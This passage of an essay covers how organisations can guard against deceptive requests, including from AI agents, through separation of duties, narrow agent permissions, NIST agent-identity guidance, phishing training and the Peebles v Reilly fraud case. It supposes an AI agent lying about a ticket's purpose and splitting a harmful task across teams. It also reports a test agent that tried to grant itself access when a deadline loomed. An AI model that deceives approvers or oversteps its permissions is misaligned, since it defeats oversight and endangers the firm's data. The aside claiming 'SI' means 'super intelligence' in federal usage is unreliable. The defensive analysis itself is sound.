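In the fourth row, the firm would have been safer with one careful approver. At a 60% overlap, the second signature stops helping once the first approver's error rate rises above about 8%. The last row suggests a better arrangement, in which one approver checks that the extension is technically correct and the other looks up the migration without relying on the ticket.

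The 1977 study offers some support for involving a second person, since its nurses could consult colleagues, though they also knew the drug. An employee can defeat a two-person rule by telling subordinates to sign, as in one of the SEC's cases. Shared logins create the same weakness because they can let one person give both approvals. The Peebles line manager, for example, said that everyone in her department knew where she kept her online banking details.

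### Separation of duties

Separation of duties divides a process into steps and gives them to different people. One person might add a new supplier, another approve the invoice, and a third match payments against the bank statement. They see different records, so a false story has to fit all the records. A clerk may believe an email about a consultancy, but the colleague who matches payments to invoices will find there is no invoice.

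At Peebles, the same line manager processed purchase invoices, made payments and reconciled the bank accounts. Bremner was supposed to clear each invoice before payment, but the fraudster was impersonating Bremner. Once the line manager had accepted the story, nobody else in the normal routine was likely to wonder where the invoice was. The finance director, who was outside that routine, raised the alarm. Lord Summers does not record what caught her attention.

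Separation of duties prevents any one employee from completing a harmful task, but it also means that none of them sees the whole task. An AI agent would benefit from this weakness if it sent three teams one ordinary ticket each. Somebody therefore needs to see all the steps, but a small firm may not have enough people for that, as when Reilly was the only person there for two days.

### Permission for one action

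A firm can also limit what its agents can do and request. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for businesses, describes one design in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. In his hypothetical example, an employee named Emily asks the company's AI assistant to get her access to a dashboard of customer data. The agent shows her what it will submit. When she confirms, the system records the agent, her account, the dashboard and the only action the agent may now take, submitting a single request for viewing access. That permission expires if the agent doesn't use it, and asking for a different dashboard requires a new confirmation.

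A designated person then approves or refuses the request. If they approve it, a separate service grants the access, using the details in the approval record and ignoring anything the agent says. If the agent tries to grant the access itself, the application blocks the attempt and records it in a log that the agent cannot edit. For riskier requests, Vuppala wants people to confirm with something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint, so that the agent cannot approve its own requests.

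He says one of his test agents did try to grant access by itself after a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. This is one developer's account of one test, but it is a believable reason to build the limit into the application instead of trusting the agent to follow instructions.

The design also helps with what security specialists call the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider manipulates a trusted program into using its privileges for the wrong party. An agent that can only submit a request has few privileges to misuse.

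But a system like this could work perfectly and still let the administrator's ticket through. The agent's login is genuine, and the firm allows it to request extensions. The ticket names one account, one database and one end date, and the administrator approves exactly that. These checks establish who is asking and what the agent may request, but the agent lied about why it wanted the extension. A log that nobody can alter would still record the false reason, "data migration".

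Narrow permissions limit what an agent can obtain by lying. A week's access to one database is less harmful than permanent access to all of them. The firm could also make the stated reason for a request easier to check by requiring a project number, which the system looks up in a record the agent cannot edit. An agent might still quote the number of a real project that doesn't need the account, so someone who knows the project would have to confirm the need.

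### Rules on agent identity

Official guidance has not solved the problem of false purposes either. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) sought comments on a NIST project to apply existing identity standards to AI agents. They asked how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action and how it "might convey the intent of its actions". A standard way to state intent would help the administrator only if someone could confirm the statement without relying on the agent. The project also excludes external agents from untrusted sources for now, so it offers little protection against an outsider's agent posing as a colleague.

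In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, the digital passes that software presents to show it has permission. Better protection makes it harder for an outsider to steal an agent's token, but makes no difference when the agent uses the token itself.

On 27 October Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, published ten principles that he wrote with three colleagues. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, they call for agents with their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, and for access that is minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. People should become involved when the stakes are higher, and the rules on what an agent may do should be separate from its own decisions about what to try. NIST acknowledges that current technology and standards do not fully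 meet all ten. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's official page, still lists it as soliciting comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty applies from 2 August 2026, but later amendments may have changed the date. The duty could help an employee who mistakes an agent called "Alex" for a human colleague. It would not have helped the administrator, who knew that the ticket came from an AI agent. Criminals are also unlikely to comply with it.

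### Training and reporting

Employers often try to prevent deception by sending staff fake phishing emails and giving a short lesson to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues analysed an eight-month randomised trial of this method, run in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare provider in California. Employees received one simulated phishing email each month. Those who clicked the link saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message.

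On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The email's subject mattered far more. Under 2% of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about holiday policy. For the holiday email, the trained groups' rates ranged from 29.9% to 32.0%, and the control group's was 31.0%. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

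The effect was small partly because few people received much training. Only those who clicked saw the lesson, more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and fewer than a quarter of people who reached the material formally completed it. People who completed interactive lessons were 19% less likely to click later, but people who finish such lessons may be more careful anyway. Ho and colleagues also found no link between clicking and how recently someone had taken the annual security course.

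These click rates do not apply to the administrator's ticket, but the trial suggests that training is a weak defence when a message looks like everyday work. Most of this training teaches people to spot flaws in a message, and the administrator's ticket has none. Teaching staff where to look up a migration might help more, though the trial did not test this.

Employers also need staff to report what gets past their filters. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) says that UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even with a 99.9% success rate, it estimates, roughly 15,000 potentially malicious emails could get through. That is roughly two for every three of its 23,000 employees.

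We know less about how often people report what they notice. Ho and colleagues describe data on clicks and training but not on reports. The closest recent figures come from the earlier survey of American workers, in which only 28% to 37% of those who would not click said they would report the email. People would surely report an ordinary ticket from a familiar agent much less often, and the earlier calculation on repeated requests showed that rare reports barely reduce an agent's chance of success.

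Employers can at least make reporting easy. Employees need a quick way to question the reason for a request, and a way to report that a request they have already granted now looks odd. The second kind of report is harder to make because it may sound like a confession. Reilly's experience could discourage employees from making one. She told the BBC in *Employee who fell for £200k email scam* that she had been unable to earn a living for four years and had feared losing her home.

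Threats may prevent clicks about as well as training does. Ho and colleagues cite a later experiment in which trained employees did no better than employees who had received only an email warning of consequences if they failed again. But threats also give employees who click a reason not to report it. UC San Diego Health told its staff that their results would not affect their jobs, which seems the better choice if the employer also wants to hear about real mistakes.

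A firm that allows reporting without blame can still discipline someone who knowingly skips a required call-back. It should judge that person differently from someone who followed the procedure and believed a lie, whatever the loss.

### Whether the employee must repay the loss

Peebles sued Reilly for the £107,984 it had not recovered. SCL's *Employees’ Contractual Duties of Care in the Face of Whaling Attacks* (2020) calls this the first reported UK case about an employee's contractual duty of care over phishing emails. The firm argued that the emails were obviously fraudulent, that making payments was not Reilly's job, and that she had ignored warnings.

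Lord Summers accepted that employees must use reasonable skill and care, and that an employer can in principle recover losses from those who do not. But he found that Reilly had not broken this duty by believing the emails and making the payments. He thought the misspellings and odd phrasing seemed more suspicious in hindsight than they would have at the time. Her line manager had suspected nothing either, and the bank had not clearly told Reilly to stop.

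Reilly had also clicked past a warning on the bank's website that described almost exactly this fraud. She had seen her line manager do the same on Friday. The judge doubted that reading the warning would have changed anything, because both people Reilly might have asked were on holiday.

He did find one breach. Reilly had moved money between the firm's accounts, apparently to fund the last payments, though nobody, not even the fraudster, had asked her to. She still did not have to repay the loss, because he considered it too unusual a result of that transfer. He also thought that if she had asked for permission, she would have emailed the fraudster, who would have agreed.

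Peebles appealed and lost. According to Scottish Legal News' *Publishing company defrauded of over £193,000 fail to appeal decision*, Lord Carloway observed that employers can generally insure against such losses, whereas few employees insure themselves against their own negligence. He also found it hard to fault Reilly when the bank, which knew about this kind of scam, had released the money.

The case doesn't protect every deceived employee. Reilly was fairly junior and had no training in paying suppliers. A trained payments clerk who ignored a clear call-back rule might well lose, and courts outside Scotland may take a different view. No AI agent was involved, but Lord Summers judged the instructions by how they appeared to Reilly. An administrator who acted on a genuine ticket from the firm's own agent would seem to have a stronger defence on that point.

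### Delay, fatigue and distrust

Most of the time spent on these checks goes to honest requests. If one ticket in 10,000 is false, as assumed earlier, checking all 10,000 at five minutes each would take more than 800 hours. Checking only the 2% that involve customer records or other sensitive data would take about 17 hours, which is much easier to justify, but it would catch the false ticket only if the firm had classified that ticket as sensitive.

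People can also become less careful with each approval when they are asked for too many. NIST warns that an agent which constantly asks for permission trains people to click "allow" to keep the work moving. It mentions "flight plans", in which a person approves a set of actions together, as one way to reduce prompts. This would suit honest agents well, but if an agent gives a false purpose, the person has only one chance to question the harmful task before approving all of it.

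Asking employees to check tickets can also create distrust. If they query 1% of genuine tickets, they will query about 100 of them for every false ticket that exists, and nearly every query will end in a tiresome explanation. Some employees will stop asking, and others may become so wary of the agent that they delay urgent security fixes. It would be better for the ticket system to look up the project automatically and involve the employee only when the record doesn't match the ticket.

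Time limits avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. An account extension can lapse after a week unless the project's owner renews it. A firm can hold payments to new payees for a few days. A three-day hold would have kept the last £93,250 in Peebles's account until after the finance director came in on Thursday. It would also have delayed payment to every genuine new supplier by three days.
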